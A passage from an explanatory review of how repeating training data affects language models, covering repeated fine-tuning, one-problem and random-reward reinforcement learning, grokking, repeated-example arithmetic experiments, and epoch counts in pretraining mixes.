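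The form of the solutions also matters. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on chains of simple arithmetic and tested them on longer chains. They compared 384,000 examples seen once with 6,000 seen 64 times. New examples were especially helpful when the solutions merged several operations into one step. When the solutions left operations out entirely, training on the 6,000 examples for 64 epochs gave worse results than training on them for one. A model can apparently copy a fully written procedure from a few examples, but if steps are missing, it tends to memorize the examples instead.

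### A cost that appears later

Developers rarely stop training after this stage, and Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested what happens when training continues. Sheikh added a small set of parameters to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained them on the model's own correct solutions. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out competition problems.

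Sheikh next trained both copies for one epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The score of the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other copy's score stayed at 94.8%. A third copy had been trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and its score did not fall. The fragility therefore came from repeating the exact texts, not from having few problems.

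A harsher version of the second stage lowered the first copy's score to 59.3%. Five updates of further reasoning training then reversed nearly all of the loss, so the ability was still there. The size of the drop varied almost fivefold between runs. Merging the added parameters into the main ones before the milder version of the second stage prevented the drop, so developers who release merged models may see less of this problem.

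### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Repetition is most extreme in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts instead of given solutions. In the usual method for mathematics, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

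In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on one problem. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and had the model write eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 per step. Training on the best single problem they report raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

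Only the problem repeats in this setting, because the model writes new solutions at every step. In that respect, the setting is closer to Sheikh's third copy than to the experiment with 400 memorized texts.

By step 100, the model was already answering its one training problem correctly almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising. When the training example was a certain geometry problem, the model's average score on six mathematics tests rose another 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. Overfitting appeared only after more than a million attempts, when the model's reasoning on the training problem became a jumble of languages mixed with the correct calculation. Even then, its answers to other problems stayed readable and accurate.

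One of the training problems shows how little new mathematics was involved. It asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7. The official answer was 12.8. Before any training, the model already gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. Wang and colleagues then changed the answer that earned the reward:

| Rewarded answer | Best MATH-500 score |
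|---|---|
| 12.8 (official) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| 929725 (absurd) | 64.4% |
| None, only a term that encourages varied answers | 63.4% |

The score in the last row is 27.4 points above the untrained model's, so about 70% of the gain required no reward. The team attribute much of the improvement in such runs to the model learning to put its answer in the expected format, although training on the sail problem brought a further gain.

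### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and assigned rewards by coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. The team also tried one-problem training on ten models, and it often failed outside the Qwen family. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on 1,209 problems raised it no higher than 43.2%.

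A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues pointed to the way Qwen2.5-Math models often write their reasoning as computer code without running it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. The training method limits how far one update can change a probability, and the team argue that this limit tends to favour whatever the model already does most.

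Another explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the model had already seen the test problems. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain disappears when the untrained model answers without a chat template, a fixed prompt layout that the untrained model handles badly.

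Neither the test problems nor the Qwen family can fully explain these results, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved copies of an OLMo model from different points in its pretraining. They trained two copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of the main pretraining run, and the other had trained on 5 billion further tokens of selected, higher-quality text. When the later copy had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Individual runs varied enormously, and the paper's most striking figures come from the best of many runs. Still, the averages show that the same training signal can improve a model much more if it has had a little more of the right pretraining.

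### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeated fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. If so, the base model can already reason soundly, but not reliably, and training makes sound reasoning the default. Teaching the model a new ability would mean enabling it to solve problems that it could not solve before, however often it tried and however well a user worded the prompt.

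Much of the evidence fits the first description. Training can work with solutions that have wrong answers, with a single nearly solved problem and, for some models, with coin tosses. Sheikh's base model already solved 94.7% of the test problems when it reasoned, but it reasoned in only 39% of its answers. After training, it reasoned in all of them. Ren and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 after training on solutions to a toy game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on real mathematics problems, with the long reasoning removed from the solutions, gave only 17.0%. The game contains almost none of the mathematics in the competition, so the model must have had that ability already. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its size, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% after training on the same game.

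But the game's solutions may also have taught the model a habit of checking and backtracking, which it then applied elsewhere. The line between drawing out an ability and teaching a new one is blurred in any case. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16, so it would usually appear to lack the ability in a test with 16 attempts. If training then raises its success rate to one half, this counts as drawing out under a strict definition, though a user would call it a new ability.

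Suppose a base model fails a kind of problem in thousands of attempts, with enough room to finish and no penalty for format. If many epochs on a few solutions then let it solve new problems of that kind, repetition would be teaching the model rather than drawing out an ability it already had. If repetition did this better than the same number of updates on fresh solutions, the advantage that Kopiczko and colleagues found would extend to new abilities. It would also count against the drawing-out reading if models gained equally whether or not their pretraining had included relevant text. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found unequal gains when they trained three small models on one problem each. All three learned their problem, but only the Llama and Qwen models, not the OLMo model, improved on others.

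Sheikh's last experiment comes closest to the test that is needed. The task was to multiply two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which the base model managed 0.2% of the time. After training on repeated solutions, it solved 37.9% of new problems, so repetition can teach a procedure. But it solved 66.3% after the same number of updates on solutions seen once. We would expect this difference if repetition is better only for abilities the model already has. However, this is a single artificial task, and the token limit is part of what makes it hard, so the base model might do better with a higher limit.

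## Small models in which repetition brings on an ability suddenly

Sheikh's model could learn base-7 multiplication from repeated solutions, but it learned better from solutions it saw once. Some much smaller networks, trained from scratch on arithmetic, learned better from repeated examples. In one case they learned a task only when their examples repeated, which is the strongest evidence so far that repetition can change what a model is able to do.

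### Grokking

In the best-known example, from *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers start again at 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. The full division table has 9,312 equations, and the network trained on a random half of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

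The network solved nearly all of its training equations within 1,000 training steps, or about 110 epochs. It showed almost no progress on the held-out half of the table for 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on that half then climbed to nearly 100% after about a million steps, or 110,000 epochs. The team called this late generalization grokking. Held-out loss had been rising for most of the wait, so an experimenter who followed the usual advice to stop when it rose would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

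Grokking depends on scarce data. In a related task, when the network trained on about a quarter of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the wait before it generalized by 40% to 50%. When it trained on a larger share, accuracy on new equations rose together with accuracy on the training equations. For one harder formula, the network never generalized, even with 95% of the table.

The extra passes therefore made up for missing examples. Grokking shows that a model can learn a rule from examples it memorized long ago, but not that repeats teach the rule better than new examples would. Testing that would require training a model with the same amount of compute on new equations only, and a table of 9,312 equations is too small to supply them.

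### What changes inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network of this kind solves new problems. Their network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each epoch was a single update on all the training pairs.

The trained network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, for five different whole numbers k. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines those of a and b with identities from school trigonometry, such as

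cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

This amounts to adding the two angles. For every possible answer c, the network then computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With a single k, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network adds the five waves together, and they all peak at once only at the correct answer.

The team tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Evidently, the network no longer relied on a memorized table.

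The team also followed the new method as it formed, and found that the network built it before its sudden improvement on new problems. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized its training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the loss calculated from those frequencies alone fell, while the ordinary held-out loss stayed high. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, which need larger parameters than the circular method does, and by epoch 14,000 the network solved nearly all new problems.

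This account of the circuit is widely accepted, but the cause of the delay is less settled. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay more generally by the overall size of the parameters. Training loss is low over a wide range of sizes, but held-out loss is low only in a narrower range, so a network can fit its examples long before it reaches a size at which it generalizes. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Different training settings can also lead to a different circuit for the same addition task, as in earlier work described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

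### Repeated examples against fresh ones

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, kept the total number of training examples fixed, counting repeats, and varied how many of them were different. This comparison is missing from the grokking experiments. They could make it because a program can generate practically unlimited arithmetic problems. Their transformers had 22 million to 35 million parameters.

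One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 1 million. The score is how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the network predicts correctly. After about a billion training examples, networks that had trained on 25 million different examples, seeing each one 42 times, scored 62. The score was 60 with 50 million different examples, 37 with 100 million, and 27 when every example was fresh. Networks with only 1 million different examples led early in training, but then overfitted and stalled at 21.

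Another task was to multiply two numbers up to 1 million and give the remainder after division by 67. These are the results after 600 million training examples:

| Different examples | Epochs | Average accuracy | Networks above 50% | Networks at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
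| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The networks in the last row always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. Charton and Kempe then extended training to 2 billion examples for 19 networks of each of the last two kinds. Five of the 19 trained on 100 million different examples learned the task, after about 20 epochs, but none of those trained on fresh examples did.

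The result is weaker for the third task, computing the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). In earlier work by Charton, this took a network with eight layers, but 4 of 30 four-layer networks learned it from repeated examples. All five networks trained on fresh examples failed. However, five networks with the same 4-in-30 chance of success would all fail about half the time.

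Another experiment suggests that repetition helps only within a certain range because learning has to happen before overfitting does. The experiment trained ten networks on the same 200,000 matrices of size 5 × 5, with different random starting parameters. After about ten epochs, six of them began to overfit and stayed at roughly 2% accuracy. The other four learned the task first and passed 95%. Unlike in grokking, the networks that overfitted early did not recover.

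The advantage of repetition may also depend on the training settings. On common divisors it persisted with dropout and light weight decay, but Charton and Kempe used one learning rate throughout. Liu, Goel and colleagues found that much of the advantage disappeared in their artificial tasks once each layer had a suitable learning rate or starting scale. Nobody has yet tried those adjustments on multiplication modulo 67.

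### A few repeated examples among many fresh ones

A developer can repeat some examples more than others. Charton and Kempe picked a small random set of examples, drew a fixed share of the training data from it, and drew the rest from a much larger set. They call this two-set training.

For common divisors, the networks trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats. A quarter of these came from a set of 50,000, so each example in that set appeared about 3,000 times. The rest came from a set of 100 million, and each appeared about 4.5 times. These networks scored 69, compared with 27 when all 100 million examples repeated equally often. (A figure caption in the paper gives 37 for that baseline.) When the larger set was replaced with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the score was 67, compared with 25 for fresh examples alone.

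The method also worked for multiplication. With 2.5 million examples repeated about 60 times each and fresh examples for the remaining three quarters of training, 15 of 26 networks reached 99% accuracy, a higher share than in any row of the table above. But this was the best of several settings. With 5 million repeated examples instead of 2.5 million, none of the 26 networks reached 99%.

In the language models of Hernandez and colleagues, a small pool that supplied a tenth of the training tokens made the models worse at predicting all other text. Here a pool with an even larger share helped, possibly because all the arithmetic examples follow the same exact rule, whereas most of what a model memorizes from a web page does not help it predict other pages.

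Charton and Kempe tried to find out why the small set helps. Choosing its examples carefully instead of at random made little difference, and so did replacing them after 25 to 100 appearances. But the repeated and fresh examples had to be in the same batch. When each batch came from only one of the two sets, the score for common divisors never rose above 15, and no network learned to multiply. Charton and Kempe suspect that networks process familiar examples differently from new ones, although a given repeated example in the common-divisor runs appeared only about once in every 200,000 examples. They did not look inside the networks to check.

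### How a repeated item can shorten a plateau

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, propose a mechanism that does not require a network to recognize familiar examples. They studied a task in which the network receives T random tokens, each a list of d numbers, and the correct answer is a fixed linear transformation of just one of them. The network has to learn which token to attend to and how to transform it.

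At first the model spreads its attention evenly over all T tokens, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of it and the transformation improves very slowly. Attention can't improve until the transformation is partly right, because until then attending to the correct token doesn't reduce the error. Attention then begins to focus, which strengthens the training signal for the transformation, and the improved transformation makes attention focus further. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then falls steeply.

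Now suppose that in a fraction p of the training sequences, the relevant token is always the same one. In a simplified network, the length of the plateau is proportional to

√d × T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

Take T = 512 and d = 256. Without repetition, p is 0 and the expression equals 16 × 512 = 8,192. With p = 0.1, the denominator is √(2.56 + 0.81), or 1.84, and the result is about 4,460. The plateau is 46% shorter. (Only the ratio matters, since the formula leaves out a constant.)

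Ordinary tokens point in random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, so each direction gets only a small share of the training signal. The repeated token always points the same way, and with p = 0.1 the inputs vary about 29 times as much in that direction as in any other. The network therefore learns to transform that direction first. Learning it is enough to make focused attention useful, and the sharper attention then speeds up learning in the other 255 directions. As a result, the plateau is also shorter on test sequences without the repeated token.

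The formula describes one token that repeats very often. With p = 0.01, it gives a plateau only 0.3% shorter than without repetition. It also doesn't directly explain two-set training, because 50,000 random examples would be spread about equally over nearly all directions and give none of them an early advantage. Charton and Kempe's result may need a different explanation.

Ordinary two-layer transformers behaved similarly, and repetition helped them more when d was larger, but the formula no longer fitted the length of their plateaus. The team also tested a task that requires induction heads, in which the network reads a list of paired tokens and has to give the partner of one token. Asking about two of the tokens more often than the rest roughly halved the learning time. The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, mattered far more, changing the length of the plateau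 by a factor of up to almost 100 in a one-layer transformer on the first task.

Zucchet and colleagues caution that repetition gives only a temporary advantage. After the plateau, a network that keeps training on the same token learns the other directions more slowly than it would from varied data. Realistic networks can also overfit. On the paired-token task, more repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but too much led networks to learn strategies that failed on data without repetition.

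### Are sudden abilities real?

Researchers have argued about sudden abilities for years, but mostly about those that appear in larger models rather than those that come from repeated data. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, and argued that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

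Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring method often creates the jump, as in the earlier example of a ten-token answer that counts only if every token is right. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when only fully correct answers counted. When the researchers counted the wrong digits in the same answers, the improvement was gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method. They did not rule out real jumps.

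Several later studies offer evidence that some of the jumps are real. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and found that they stayed at chance on four difficult tests until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The team also checked two multiple-choice tests using the probability of the correct option, which can change smoothly, and the threshold remained. But performance improved gradually past the threshold, so the curve bends there more than it jumps.

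*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to another kind of evidence, training runs that differ only in their random seed, some of which learn a task while others do not. The average over such runs can appear to improve gradually even though no single run did.

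*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't tell which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) goes further and argues that only examining the network itself can show that it has a new capability.

### Four tests for a change in kind

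If repetition changes a model qualitatively, the new ability should extend to examples that were never repeated, the sudden improvement should still appear under a different metric, the network's internal computation should change, and the advantage of repetition should grow as the task gets harder. All four tests are useful because a model can easily pass one and fail another.

The small models give the clearest evidence of transfer. Power and colleagues tested their network on equations it had never trained on, and Charton and Kempe generated new test problems for every evaluation. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, moderate repetition also helped on data without any repeats. Memorized answers alone therefore can't explain any of these gains.

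Changing the metric doesn't remove the jump in grokking, since held-out loss also falls steeply. The same is true of the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' task, which they measured by squared error. For multiplication modulo 67, Charton and Kempe report only accuracy, but long answers can't be responsible for the jump, because each answer is a single digit in the base-1000 notation the networks use. The networks also improved in steps, with a long pause just above 50%, and runs with the same data ended on different steps. The evidence is weaker for common divisors, because networks trained on fresh examples learned some of them too, so the rise from 27 to 62 could be a difference of degree.

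The clearest example of a new mechanism is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its answers and later computes them by adding angles on a circle. However, networks trained on more of the addition table generalize without the delay, so this mechanism doesn't seem to require heavy repetition. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, the same focused attention forms with or without repeated examples, but it forms sooner with them. Nobody has yet examined the networks that learned multiplication from repeated examples.

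The remaining test is whether repetition changes the exponent or only the constant in the relationship between training time and task difficulty. If repetition always halves the time a network needs, it changes only the constant, and a developer could get the same result by training on fresh examples for twice as long. If it changes the exponent, the advantage grows with the difficulty of the task, and training on fresh examples eventually becomes impractically slow.

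Zucchet and colleagues' formula passes this test in one respect. Without repetition, the plateau grows as d^0.5. With p fixed at 0.1, it approaches 10 × T as d grows, so the exponent of d falls from 0.5 to 0. Repetition shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.8 at d = 256 and by a factor of 10 at d = 10,000. But the plateau still grows in proportion to T, and the result applies only to the start of learning in a simplified network.

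Charton and Kempe did not measure how training time grows with the difficulty of multiplication. Their networks failed after training on 2 billion fresh examples but might have succeeded after 10 billion, in which case repetition would only have made the ability appear sooner. To find out, an experimenter could train on fresh examples for much longer, with several divisors besides 67, and compare the circuits of the networks that succeed.

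## How developers repeat chosen sources in a training mix

Charton and Kempe got some of their best results by mixing a small, heavily repeated set of examples into a much larger one. Developers of language models also repeat some of their data more than the rest, but mainly because good text is scarce. They take most of the training tokens from web pages and the rest from smaller sources, such as encyclopedias, mathematics, code and synthetic text written by other models. If a small source makes up a large share of the mix, the model has to train on it several times.

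### Epoch counts in released models

Galactica's developers trained it on its entire corpus for 4.25 epochs. Later developers have mostly repeated selected sources, and *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of their reports. Phi-4 improved with up to 12 epochs on synthetic text. SmolLM2 plateaued early when its developers repeated mathematical data for about ten epochs. Olmo 3's developers capped repetition at four to seven epochs.

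*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that each trained for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, give epoch counts by source for Soofi S, a model with about 32 billion parameters trained on roughly 27 trillion tokens.

| Model | Source | Epochs | What the developers report |
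|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | All training text | 4.25 | Held-out loss fell for four epochs, and the largest model began to overfit at the start of the fifth |
| Phi-4 | Synthetic text | Up to 12 | Further gains |
| SmolLM2 | Mathematics | About 10 | An early plateau |
| Olmo 3 | Selected sources | At most 4–7 | A limit they set themselves |
| Loopie | High-quality web text | 4 | A choice based on earlier tests |
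| Soofi S | Best German web pages | 8.4 | Highest average scores among the fully open models compared |
| Soofi S | Mathematical web pages | 4 | As above |
| Soofi S | Better web pages and synthetic text | 2–6 | As above |
| Soofi S | Medium-quality web pages | 0 | As above |

Soofi S led the next-best fully open model by 1.5 points in English and 5.9 in German. Those scores depend on the whole recipe, so they don't show that 8.4 was the best number of epochs for the German pages. The team planned 8.4 epochs, but the model probably saw those pages about seven times, because the first phase of training used about 20 of the 23 trillion tokens that the team had prepared. For the next phase, the team switched to a newer German collection instead of repeating the old one.

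Most developers disclose little more than a total token count, as Droste and colleagues point out, and readers can infer almost nothing about repetition from a total. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens, an average of 1.1 passes. Yet the company concluded that it had repeated the most valuable parts of the larger model's data too much. Epoch counts for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to be public.

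### Why a small test run misleads

Developers usually choose a mix by trying several on short runs. The number of passes over a source is

R = h × D / U

where h is the source's share of the mix, D the number of training tokens and U the number of unique tokens in the source. Suppose a source has 10 billion tokens and supplies 10% of the mix. A test run of 100 billion tokens passes over it once. The full run of 10 trillion tokens, with the same proportions, passes over it 100 times. The test therefore can't show whether the full run will overfit.

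Zhou and colleagues call this a repetition mismatch and measured how much it can mislead a developer. They mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the share of Wikipedia that gave a 1.17-billion-parameter model the lowest loss on other Wikipedia articles. The best share was 15% in the full run of 3.7 billion tokens, but 100% in a run one sixteenth as long. Training only on Wikipedia takes two passes over the articles in the short run and would take 32 in the full run.

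Their remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. If the test uses a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of the articles, each article appears as often as it would in the full run. The predicted share was then off by 10 percentage points instead of 85, and testing each mix took about 6% of the full run's tokens. The remedy failed for a model with 30 million parameters, which did best with about 24 passes and couldn't learn enough from so few articles. With two scarce sources, a single short test was not enough, but tests at two lengths were enough to find the best mix for a model with 757 million parameters.

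Those tests used the same model size as the full run. Developers would like to test on smaller models, but the best number of passes can change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) used 100 million tokens from each source and kept that source at 80% of the mix. At 520 million parameters, the best of the seven numbers they tried was 8 passes for medical papers and 12 for court decisions. Using the number that was best at 80 million parameters instead raised the loss by 0.85 nats for medical papers and 2.49 nats for court decisions. They did better by extrapolating the loss for each number of passes from three small model sizes, then testing only the three most promising numbers on the large model, which always included the best of the seven.

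*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* reports that the best number of passes was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text, rising slightly with model size. In these experiments, larger models were given a larger source, and every model had at least 2.5 unique tokens from the source per parameter, while Wang and Kanamori's largest model had 0.2. The two results are therefore compatible, and a developer who tests on a smaller model should shrink the source in proportion. These numbers come from runs with a constant learning rate. Models overfitted after fewer passes when the rate declined from early in training, as it often does in practice.

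### How much repetition a mix allows

When a source is repeated within a mix, the model trains on other text between repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of repetition in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the scarce source was German text and the rest of the mix was English. The number of passes over the German text that gave the lowest loss on German was as high as 15 to 20.

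The team contrast this with the four-epoch rule, but that rule only estimates how long repeated text remains nearly as good as new text. Even without a mix, repeats can keep lowering the loss for much longer, as they did for 59 epochs in one of the 2023 experiments.

The number of passes predicted overfitting better than the source's share of the mix did. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. The larger model trained for about five times as long, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German data.

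To choose a share without testing every one, Sedova and colleagues extended the 2023 formula for effective data:

D' = (1 − h)D + τU[1 + k(1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))]

L = E + A/D'^α + γh

The first term of D' counts the ordinary text, all of it new. The second counts the scarce text with the usual discount for repeats, and τ is the value of one of its tokens relative to an ordinary one. The term γh penalizes giving the scarce source a large share. The other letters are fitted constants. In a typical case, choosing the share with the formula wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share found by testing, and choosing it with a formula that treated repeats as new text wasted 88%. For any fixed share, though, the predicted loss can only fall as training continues, while the measured loss eventually rose.

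A developer with a small specialist collection can also save it for fine-tuning. Baek, Maini and colleagues tested this choice in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) with collections of symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, each containing 300 million tokens. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on up to 200 billion tokens, with or without one of the collections in the mix, and then fine-tuned each model on that collection until held-out loss stopped falling. Including the collection from the start lowered the final loss by 0.8% to 2.0%. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained with the collection beat a 3-billion-parameter model that trained on it only in fine-tuning. Models began to overfit after about five epochs of fine-tuning on the collection alone, but they could repeat it dozens of times in pretraining.

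The best share of the training mix fell as the runs grew longer. For music, it was 10% in runs of under 30 billion tokens, then 5%, then 2% after about 240 billion. At that length, a 5% share amounts to 40 passes over the collection, and a 2% share to 16.

The paper advises developers to add specialist text as early as possible, but one of its results is an exception. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding them at 1% of the mix for the last 20 billion tokens of training worked better than including them from the start. The model saw the music about seven times on this schedule, as it would with a 0.1% share throughout training, so the later timing itself seems to have helped.

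Repeating a source may do little harm outside its own subject. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, replacing new mathematics data with two or four passes over a smaller amount barely changed the loss on scientific papers or news. Repeating a small pool of data did the most damage to small models at hundreds of passes, far more than the two or four used here.

### Good text again or worse text once

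A developer can add lower-quality text instead of repeating its best text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance fitted a formula for this tradeoff in *InfoLaw* (2026). They ranked web pages by quality, divided them into six groups and gave each group a share of the mix. In one comparison with 850-million-parameter models, a mix that repeated the best 5% of pages 16 times did about as well early in training as one that repeated them 10 times, but it then improved more slowly and ended with a higher loss.

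In the formula, the model collects information from every group i:

information = Σ fᵢ Uᵢ log D × (1 − e^(−λRᵢ/log D))

L = 3.74 × information^−0.044

Here Uᵢ is the number of unique tokens the model trains on from the group, Rᵢ is the number of passes over them, and fᵢ is the information per token, which falls by 60% from each group to the next. The constant λ grows with model size, so a larger model learns more on the first pass and gains less from repeats.

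The team fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 7 billion. The predictions were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most. Because doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%, these small errors in the loss correspond to much larger errors in the information, more than 20% in the worst case.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of source text, the formula recommends these mixes. The numbers of passes follow from the recommended shares:

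| Training tokens | Best 5% of pages | Next 15% | Next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 55% of the mix, 6.6 passes | 44%, 1.8 passes | Under 1% |
| 500 billion | 50%, 9.9 passes | 49%, 3.3 passes | Under 1% |
| 800 billion | 44%, 14 passes | 43%, 4.6 passes | 13%, 1.0 pass |
| 1 trillion | 40%, 16 passes | 39%, 5.2 passes | 21%, 2.1 passes |

As compute grows, the extra training tokens come partly from repeating the best pages more times and partly from worse pages, so the best pages make up a smaller share of the mix. Larger models should repeat the best pages less. For 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 9 passes for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 6.6 for the larger model.

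The team tested one recommended mix by training a 2.5-billion-parameter model on it, and that mix beat the others they tried. Like the 2023 formula, though, their method can't predict that another pass will make the model worse.

Sedova and colleagues saw the same shift when they varied how strictly they filtered web pages. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, keeping the top 5% of pages gave the lowest loss, and after that the top 10% did better. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which the model saw repeated far more often.

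Poolside acted on a similar finding when it developed its second model. It loosened its web filters and recovered about a third of the high-quality pages that the old ones had rejected. It also replaced much of the repetition of small sources with rephrased text and used an automated method to set each source's share of the mix. The Loopie developers used a narrower selection and repeated it four times, because they had found that this can beat one pass over a larger collection of lower average quality. Both choices can be right, since the Loopie models trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens at this stage and Poolside's on more than 30 trillion.

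### Waiting until the model has forgotten

A developer can also choose when to repeat text. Zuo and colleagues suggest repeating text only once the model has begun to forget it. To measure forgetting, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text without repetition and compared its loss on earlier training text with its loss on unseen text. The difference was largest for text from about 150 million tokens earlier and had mostly faded for text from 1 to 5 billion tokens earlier. The difference faded at the same rate early and late in training.

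They then trained models of that size on 800 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with varying amounts of web text. The order never changed, so each passage came back after a fixed number of tokens, or one cycle. Scores on competition mathematics peaked after about 30 epochs with a cycle of 850 million tokens, about 125 with 950 million, and 175 with 1.6 billion. Doubling the cycle to 3.2 billion made little difference.

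The longer gaps can't explain all of the improvement, because longer cycles also contained more web text. Making web text just 6% of the mix raised scores far above those from mathematics alone, although it hardly lengthened the cycle.

Forgetting is also a weak guide for long runs. In the 10-trillion-token run described earlier, the scarce source is repeated every 100 billion tokens, long after this small model would have forgotten it. A rule based only on forgetting would allow all 100 passes, but overfitting can still build up over many widely spaced repeats. Zuo and colleagues therefore add a limit on the number of epochs, which developers have to find by testing. They expect larger models to forget more slowly and need longer gaps, but have tested only one model size and have not yet built a system that schedules repeats during training.

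## What repetition does to forecasts of a data shortage

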